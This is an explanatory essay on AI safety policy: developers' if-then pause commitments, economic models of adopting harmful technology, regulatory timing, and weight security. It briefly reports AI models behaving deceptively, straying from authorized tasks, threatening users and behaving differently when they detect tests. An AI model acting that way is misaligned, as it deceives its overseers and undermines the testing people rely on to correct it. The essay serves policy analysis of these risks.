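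According to a research project at the University of Southampton, a plan like this requires that people detect the change and decide in time, and that enough lead time remains. The agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026, and says it is "actively assessing options" for upgrading or replacing the barrier. No one has yet said who will pay the £20 billion. Some officials also doubt that the upstream work, which would reduce reliance on the barrier, is feasible with so many landowners involved. But 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes depend on the estuary's defences. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, so many people have already built there that no government is likely to refuse to protect them in the end, though it could easily act late.

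### If-then commitments by AI developers

Some AI developers have similarly tried to defer expensive safety measures by promising to take them once their models become dangerous enough to need them. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

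A year later Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that such promises should become general practice. A developer would promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay if necessary. These promises are attractive, he argues, because people who disagree about whether major risks are imminent can still agree on what to do if they appear. When the paper came out, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had promised to publish similar ones by February 2025. Not all of them did, but the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks later that year. California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks in their laws.

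A trigger such as "if a model has capability X" fires only once the model has reached the dangerous level, which is far too late to start building a protection that takes two years. Some frameworks included a margin. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. But the promise to delay is still important, because only a pause could make up the lost time if the margin proved too small.

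Developers have kept some of these commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. In doing so, it accepted the risk of a false alarm. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The resulting gap may have been small, but the timing is what one would expect from a company under pressure to redefine a commitment that was about to take effect.

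On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had hoped that the industry would come to agree on the risks, but that had not happened, according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

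The company also said that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. This is a real difficulty, because a test can show that a model fails at something, but when a model passes, testers may still not know whether it could do serious harm in the world.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and external review. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and adds an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The published reports let outsiders see more of the company's reasoning than a single threshold did, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

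It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than that it broke it, because it changed the policy openly and didn't say that it had reached a point where the old one would have made it pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, an Anthropic employee writes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic board member used the same image and preferred more flexible responses.

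People bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and anyone could have foreseen that pausing alone would put it at a disadvantage. If its promise depended on rivals following, it was only as reliable as the chance that they would. Anthropic had not quite offered the firm limit that some outsiders counted on, though it did little to correct them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was more explicit, allowing the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

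The argument about competitors may still be right. It is strongest if a company that pauses loses its influence and nobody else slows down. It is weaker if the company's own new models make its rivals hurry, which seems likely in a market with only a few leaders. A promise to pause if the others do avoids much of this problem because the company gives up nothing until they agree, but it also protects nobody until then.

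Other critics object to if-then commitments altogether. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have written in 2020. A sensible trigger then might have been that an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done such things, and nobody paused. One can reply that hindsight makes it easy to pick triggers that have already fired, and that a model deceiving its testers in an experiment is less alarming than it sounded in 2020. That may be true, but developers can say the same about every trigger as it approaches. The Thames planners mostly moved their deadlines closer as they learned more, whereas the most important revision of Anthropic's policy removed the obligation to stop. (The planners, admittedly, have no competitors trying to flood London first.)

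*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* describes the approach more bluntly as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". This is unfair to a commitment with a generous margin, but fairly accurate for one whose trigger is set at the dangerous level.

### The pauses of late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause work on frontier models, the most capable ones, warning that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before. The timing proves little about Anthropic's motive, but it shows why outsiders want more assurance than a company's word.

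In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch when its tests go badly. It is weaker evidence about a pause in development, because OpenAI had already trained the model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders cannot tell how close other models came to failing.

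Then, on 30 November, Anthropic did roughly what it had stopped promising to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

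A defender of the February decision could fairly say that flexibility worked, since Anthropic paused without a threshold forcing it to. A critic could answer that a company free to choose its pauses will choose ones that do it little harm. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay at one company does little while its rivals carry on, as Kaplan had said in February. *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international agreement.

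The 14-day rule gives Anthropic time to notice a problem before a new model helps build the next one, if the tests can find the problem in two weeks. It leaves hardly any time to build a remedy, so any protection with a long lead time has to be ready before the model is.

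## Economic models of adopting a technology that may prove harmful

The pauses of late 2026 were judgements about single models. Economists have asked more generally how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful, if it can't always give the technology up afterwards. A regulator who delays adoption is acting early on the danger, while one who allows it is deferring the danger.

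### When a sector should switch

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, which a "disaster" would reveal. The longer none occurs, the more confident people become that none will. After a disaster, every sector using the new technology would want to switch back, but some could not. For example, schools that relied on language models might be unable to withdraw them even after finding that students learned less.

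A sector should use the new technology this year if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

where

- Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their yearly growth rates;
- α measures how well the new technology suits the sector;
- δ is the yearly harm after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality;
- ρ is the discount rate;
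- μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is;
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the cost of being stuck.

Suppose the old technology has quality 1 and grows at 1% a year, the new one has quality 1.2 and grows at 3%, α is 1, δ is 2 and the discount rate is 5%. Switching gains 0.2 this year. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output, worth 1 / 0.04 = 25 in present value. It also suffers harm that exceeds the new technology's output by 1.2 / 0.02 = 60 in present value. If μ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the chance of a disaster in a given year is 2%, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 85 × η, where η is the chance of being stuck. If η is 50%, the expected loss is 0.85, which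 is more than the gain of 0.2, so the sector should wait. If η is 10%, the expected loss is 0.17 and the sector should switch.

If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, the harm to a stuck sector doubles from 60 to 120. Even with a 10% chance of being stuck, the expected loss is 0.29, so the sector should wait. The table also shows how long it should wait if no disaster happens in the meantime.

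| Chance of being stuck | Growth of new technology | Gain this year | Expected loss | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.2 | 0.17 | Now |
| 10% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.29 | After nearly 2 years |
| 50% | 3% | 0.2 | 0.85 | After about 9 years |
| 50% | 4% | 0.2 | 1.45 | After about 12 years |

Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption because the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not a given sector uses it. A sector that waits a year loses only that year's 0.2 and later gets the improved version. But a sector that adopts the technology and gets stuck with it suffers a harm that grows as fast as the technology does. As the technology's growth rate, g_N, approaches the discount rate, the present value of that harm grows without limit and the best level of adoption falls to zero.

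This result depends on harm growing with capability. If the harm were fixed at 2.4 a year, its value at the start of the example, the expected loss at a 50% chance of being stuck would be 0.28 with 3% growth and 0.24 with 4%. Faster growth would then favour switching sooner, because a stuck sector would eventually outgrow the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman report the same reversal in an appendix, but argue that many feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less obvious for the harm to students who stop doing their own homework. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), also limits the claim to large damages.

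Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and harm of one to five times a sector's output. It also assumes that half the sectors cannot switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and at 3.8% it should take almost 60. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that nothing is wrong.

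Firms will generally move sooner than this, because other people bear part of the harm. In the sector with a 10% chance of being stuck and 4% growth, if firms would bear only half the harm, their expected loss is 0.05 instead of 0.29, so they switch at once. A yearly tax of 0.24 on using the technology would make them wait. But the right tax differs from sector to sector, and a single tax cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt. A social media company, for instance, may profit from AI-made disinformation that does great damage to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, which bars the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to adopt it.

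### If only use reveals the harm

This model assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the new technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that much depends on this assumption.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. If a laboratory will find out by the second period whether the technology is harmful, people should wait for the result. But if only use can reveal the harm, and people can stop using the technology afterwards, they should all adopt it immediately. They lose 0.2 on average in the first period, but then have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second from a technology they know to be safe, for an average total gain of 0.4.

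In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. The next table gives the share that should adopt in the first period for three probabilities of harm, assuming that a laboratory, where there is one, always finds out whether the technology is harmful.

| Chance of harm | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
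|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the disagreement about how fast to adopt is about which column is realistic. People who want fast adoption usually have the first column in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is close to the last column, though only some of its sectors get stuck. In the second column, a technology with a 35% chance of being harmful does more harm than good on average, but nearly half the economy should still adopt it to find out whether it is harmful.

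AI probably belongs in different columns for different harms. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the test, as many medicines do, and badly when the harm depends on how people react, as with a new social media algorithm. By that reasoning, developers could test whether a model can help build weapons before releasing it, but the only way to learn how AI affects schooling is to try it in schools. Learning by use also requires the harm to be noticeable while it is still small. If the first sign is a catastrophe, the first column does not apply, even if contracts allow cancelling.

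### Doubling down on the leading path

Gans's other model, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised 2025), concerns what researchers should work on. It has two competing designs, either of which may be harmful. Light-water nuclear reactors are a historical example of one design pulling ahead of its competitors. The US Navy chose them for submarines, and companies then invested in them for power stations.

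Researching both designs helps have B ready if A proves harmful, but Gans finds that putting more than half of the research into A can be better, even after people have learned that A is harmful. Suppose each successful round of research adds 1 to a design's value, and a harmful design does 1.5 of harm. After one successful round, A is worth −0.5, and nobody should use it. A second would raise its value to 0.5. A first successful round on B would make it worth 1 minus 1.5 times the chance that B is harmful too. If that chance is 40%, B would be worth 0.4, so improving A is better. If it is 20%, B would be worth 0.7, and more of the research should go to B.

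The argument holds only if the harm is moderate and stays constant as the technology improves. If harm grew in proportion to quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, further research could never make a harmful design worthwhile. The same is true in this example if the harm exceeds 2, since the model allows only two rounds. Markets can still get the balance wrong, because researchers choose the path with the best average return and ignore how their choice affects other researchers' chances. Too many of them can therefore crowd into the leading design, even when it should get most of the effort.

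### Liability against prior restriction

Gans then compares four policies a government could adopt once it knows that A is harmful. A ban on research into A is the worst, because firms keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good, and nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on using A is better. A tax equal to the harm is at least as good as that ban, since it stops firms from using the version worth 1 but lets them use an improved one worth 2.

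Liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax. Its advantage comes from how it affects the use of B, whose harm nobody has proved. Gans assumes that a government will not tax a harm it merely suspects. Under liability, firms that use B know they may have to pay later, so they take the possible harm into account today.

This is a good argument against banning technologies too readily, but it doesn't support a general rule of suing later instead of regulating now. A tax on *expected* harm could do as well as any other policy in the model, so liability comes out ahead partly because Gans rules out that tax as impractical. The argument also assumes that courts can work out who caused the harm and how large it was, which Gans admits is optimistic. Firms in the model can drop either design after the first period at no cost, which leaves out the irreversibility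 that makes prior restriction attractive to Acemoglu and Lensman. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition gets stronger if the harm is very large.

Liability weakens when the harm is more than a firm can pay. In the example, a firm using B after one round can pay only the 1 it has earned, but could cause 1.5 of harm. At a 40% chance of harm, it expects to pay 0.4, while the expected harm is 0.6. B therefore looks safer than it is, so too many firms use it. Liability still works better than the tax here, because the tax on B would be zero.

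A company can gain far less from preventing a catastrophe than other people would. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion on safety. The spending would save other people about $5 billion on average, but it would save the company only about $0.05 billion, because bankruptcy limits its loss to what it owns. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, notes a partly offsetting effect. Safety spending effectively costs less for a firm that may go bankrupt, because victims might otherwise have taken the money. This effect is small when the catastrophe is rare, and in the example it reduces the effective cost of the safety spending by only about half a per cent.

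A government can require such a company to buy insurance, which the company has little reason to buy voluntarily. If the premium equals the expected payout, $100 billion of cover costs $1 billion, and the safety measure would save the company half of that, which is less than the $1 billion the measure costs. The measure pays for itself only with about $200 billion of cover, and only if the insurer can tell that it works. The insurer would then be judging the company's safety before any harm has occurred, which makes the insurance requirement a form of prior restriction. Paying compensation afterwards also does not help meet the third condition if money cannot repair the harm.

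### A regulator who loses power while learning

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a short chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that by the time a regulator knows which rule is best, the industry may be able to block it. All the models so far assume that the government can still act freely at that point. Callander agrees with Gans that people learn about AI mostly by using it, but adds that an industry gains political power as it grows, because it acquires employees who vote, money for campaigns and a public that likes its products. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the American elections of 2024.

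In Gans's terms, adoption may change from reversible to irreversible while people are still learning about the technology. For the technology with a 40% chance of harm, full adoption was worth 0.4 if people could stop and −0.4 if they could not. By a rough calculation, adopting it to learn is then worthwhile only if the government has at least an even chance of being able to stop it afterwards.

The same politics can lock in a technical approach. Companies that enter the market first gain influence first, and can lobby for standards that suit their own designs. Later entrants expect this and copy those designs, because a rival with a different design is easier to force out of the market through regulation. Callander regards this as pure waste. When a design stays ahead because engineers have had more practice with it, users at least benefit from that practice.

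The chapter gives a verbal argument and does not test it, and one industry in one election is thin evidence. Congress did regulate steamboats, drugs and chemicals over their makers' objections, though it took decades. But the proposed remedies are modest enough to be worth considering even if Callander is only partly right. One is to give an agency clear authority over AI before anyone knows what rules it should make. Callander suggests that finance would look different today if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the scandals of the 2000s. The other is to keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single group has everything it needs to dominate politics.

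Callander hopes that a divided industry would also tell regulators more, as rival companies lobby against one another. That hope is in tension with a model by Callander and Li, which the chapter also cites, in which more market competition makes it harder to get companies to reveal what they know about harm.

### Newer models

Several papers from 2026 model both learning by use and learning by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also include a company that may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm. They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company may scale the technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself. If the company stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and because it is keener on the technology than society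 is, society benefits from its caution too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than this one, whatever the company knows. In a version with a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. That is an advantage over the promises to pause that developers have withdrawn. But the paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would enforce them. Callander would presumably expect the company to try to influence all three.

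Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. The paper takes its numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts, and competition from rivals allows at most 12 months of delay. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

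That fits into the 30 months available only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no policy can keep both promises. At 69%, the company can keep both by spending the first year entirely on safety and then developing the models on the original schedule. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so the same development work needs an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. At that productivity, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe under this policy at 8%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a regulator who must fix the shares of computing power before knowing how productive safety research is. It looks for the rule that would do least badly, compared with the best rule in hindsight, across a range of possibilities.

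*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single firm deciding whether to adopt AI. It finds that rapid progress can make committing to today's systems less attractive and running small trials more attractive. A trial is worth paying for only if it improves the later decision, so a polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing has almost no value. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, but a regulator could apply the same test to a company that calls its product launch an experiment.

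None of these models uses measured values for the quantities that determine the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. There are also no good estimates of how fast harm grows with capability, or how often users would be unable to switch back to the old technology.

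Small errors in these numbers matter. In the first worked example, the sector should switch if its chance of being stuck is below about 12%, and wait if it is above that. With 4% growth, the dividing line is about 7%. No regulator today could say whether hospitals or banks are above or below either line. But the chance of being stuck may be the easiest of the missing numbers to estimate, because a hospital could turn off its AI systems for a week and see what stops working.

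## Which AI safety measures must come before the harm

Lawmakers have to decide how to treat AI while nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Some of their advisers would wait until the harms are clearer. Others think the evidence may come too late, or that nobody will collect it unless a law requires them to.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares regulation to the option to invest. A regulator can act now or keep the option to act later, much as Pindyck's firm can build its factory now or next year. A new rule therefore has to be worth more than the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while regulators wait. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, agencies can protect consumers and recall products, and victims can sue.

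The comparison is fair, but a regulator that waits, unlike Pindyck's firm, may find that the remedy is no longer available, and other people bear most of the losses from its delay. Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". But detecting a danger requires somebody to be looking for it already, so even under this argument for waiting, some measures are needed now.

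A second argument for waiting is that early AI laws go out of date. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how this happened to the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first wrote rules for finished applications, then hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could make models more capable by letting them compute for longer before answering, and the thresholds do not count that computing power.

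California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), by contrast, warns that ordinary models will soon exceed thresholds based on computing power. Both can happen at once, in which case the law burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones.

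An outdated law does lasting damage only if lawmakers fail to correct it. Dickinson and Frazier expect them to fail, because companies adapt to a statute and then defend it. One of their examples is a California fire-safety rule for furniture, which became a national standard in practice and filled homes with flame retardants that may be toxic. California took nearly four decades to revise it. Dickinson and Frazier would rather let courts apply old principles such as negligence. If lawmakers must act, they recommend sunset clauses, reviews, and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the agency can enforce it.

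### The case for acting on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. The evidence is also slow to arrive. Developers keep much of it to themselves, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

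Put this way, the dilemma favours neither side, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that it favours early action on *process* regulation. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, while *substantive* regulation limits what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule, and a ban on an ingredient is substantive. Because process rules produce evidence, a lack of evidence is a reason to pass them, even though it can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules.

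Their argument rests on the claim that the evidence will not appear by itself. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the episode. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could later use the documents in court. A government may wait for years without learning much, unlike the town in the earlier example, which only had to wait for its laboratory.

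Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The comparison is only partly fair. By 1965, the date of their tobacco example, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that existed. There is much less evidence for the worst harms people fear from AI. Their example of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a closer match. It flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and those successes had made engineers less attentive to safety warnings.

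Process rules cost money. Dickinson and Frazier note that a single environmental impact statement in the United States can cost $250,000 to $2 million, and that audits are mostly for show if the agency has nobody who can evaluate them. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the 15 measures require. That reply works well for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model, but it would not justify extending the same duties to small companies.

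The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but supports rules on transparency and reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers do. Much of the remaining disagreement is about measures that are burdensome and hard to reverse.

### Radical optionality

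Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have turned this partial agreement into a strategy that they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. The strategy has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
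2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. Governments will have to oversee them to some degree, because they will have military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do so will take years.

Without the fourth assumption, a government could wait and hire the experts once it needed them. Suppose transformative AI will arrive within the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and a capable agency takes four years to build. A government that starts today has a 40% chance of being too late, and that chance rises to 70% if it starts in three years.

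Winter and Bullock want developers to report to the government on their most advanced models and publish the less sensitive information. They would also protect more whistleblowers, since California's recent law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They want government testing of models, security standards against theft, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. They would have agencies, rather than statutes, define which models the rules cover, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature.

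The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the public money and political effort that go into this. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth the money, given what is at stake. But that reasoning would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, so it is little help in setting priorities. Expert staff are also scarcer than money. The UK's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, and Winter and Bullock still consider the UK figure far too low.

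Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian might worry that the plan gives the government new tools and that it will imagine problems to use them on. Winter and Bullock answer that reports, tests and trained staff do not give the government power to ban anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

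Others object that flexible agencies weaken democratic control, or that private bodies could regulate instead. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control can conflict, but expect an unprepared government to act less democratically in a crisis. The leading proposals for private regulation would still need a competent public office to license the regulators.

The strategy has a different weakness. It does much to keep remedies available, which is the first condition, but much less to ensure that anyone uses them, which is the fourth. Winter and Bullock say that substantive rules may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't specify what would trigger those rules, so an agency could collect good reports for ten years without acting on them.

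### Seven measures compared

The formula for the town's filter gives a rough test for each measure. If the measure costs C, which nobody can recover, and delay would lose L if the danger is real, it is better to act now when the chance that the danger is real is above

C / (C + L)

Suppose a reporting rule costs 5 million, and delaying it would lose 500 million if the danger is real. The rule is worth passing now if the chance of danger is above 1%. If a ban on some use of AI costs 500 million in lost benefits, and delaying it would also lose 500 million if the danger is real, the chance has to be above 50%. Both thresholds assume that waiting would settle whether the danger is real. If we would learn less than that by waiting, the case for acting now is stronger, provided that the measure is worth its cost on average.

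The table applies the four conditions to seven measures. Its entries are rough judgements, and the lead times exclude the time spent on political argument over whether to act.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost of adding it later | What waiting would teach | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Months | Same price, but earlier incidents may be lost | Little | No |
| Government testing capacity | 1 to 4 years | Similar price, but no experience when it is needed | Whether AI progress stalls | No |
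| Security of model weights | Months for basic steps, years for protection against spies | High, and nobody can undo a theft | Which attacks are most likely | Only some of the costliest steps |
| Safeguards before publishing weights | Weeks to months | Impossible for copies already downloaded | A lot, if publication waits too | No, but publication can |
| Verification features in chips | Months in software, 2 to 3 years in hardware | Replacing chips already sold | Whether governments need them and whether they are secure | The requirement can, the design work cannot |
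| Liability rules | Years | Too late to deter earlier harm | Which duties courts can apply | The details can |
| Limits on particular uses | Months | Moderate, until people depend on the use | A lot | Often |

### Reporting and testing

California passed SB 53, its law on advanced AI models, in September 2025, and companies had to start reporting serious incidents about three months later, in January 2026. A legislature could copy the rule just as easily in 2028, but it could not recover what companies failed to record in 2026, and its officials would have missed two years of practice at reading the reports.

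Reporting also takes little effort. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

The rules still need testing in use. California's definition of a serious incident mainly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Near misses could fall outside this definition, even though they are the events a government would most want to learn from. Lawmakers are more likely to notice such a gap once they see which incidents get reported.

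Testing capacity takes longer to build because it depends on people. The British government set up a taskforce in 2023, turned it into an institute that November, and published its first test results the following May. That is about as fast as a government can expect to move, and the project had strong support from the prime minister. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to give it a permanent legal basis and more money.

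Much of this spending will be wasted if AI progress stalls, but a government that waits to find out may need the testers immediately. The argument for sunrise clauses also supports spending early, because rules that take effect only once an agency can enforce them will never start unless someone builds the agency. A clean test result should not be the only protection, though, since models can behave differently when they detect a test.

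### Keeping weights secret, and publishing them

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before release can hold the model back, but only if nobody has stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock therefore treat security as a way to keep other remedies available. They want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards and make them a condition of federal contracts.

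A company can restrict staff access within months, but protection against foreign intelligence services may require changes to hardware, buildings and hiring, which are cheaper to plan into a new data centre than to retrofit. A company that waits would learn which attacks are most common, but it could learn this from a theft it cannot reverse.

Keeping a model's weights secret becomes less valuable over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best *open-weight* ones, whose weights anyone can download, so stopping a theft may delay the spread of an ability by only about a year. The delay matters most when the stolen model can do something dangerous that no public model can, so those models should get the strictest protection first.

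Deliberately publishing a model's weights is just as permanent. Websites can take down their copies, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can neither monitor them nor make them install a correction.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot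 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test. The model gets the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to take control of the software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Maier and Constantin, 2026) reports the scores shown in the table.

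| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The step worked by Moonshot's own standard, because the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. But as Maier notes, the released version's 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

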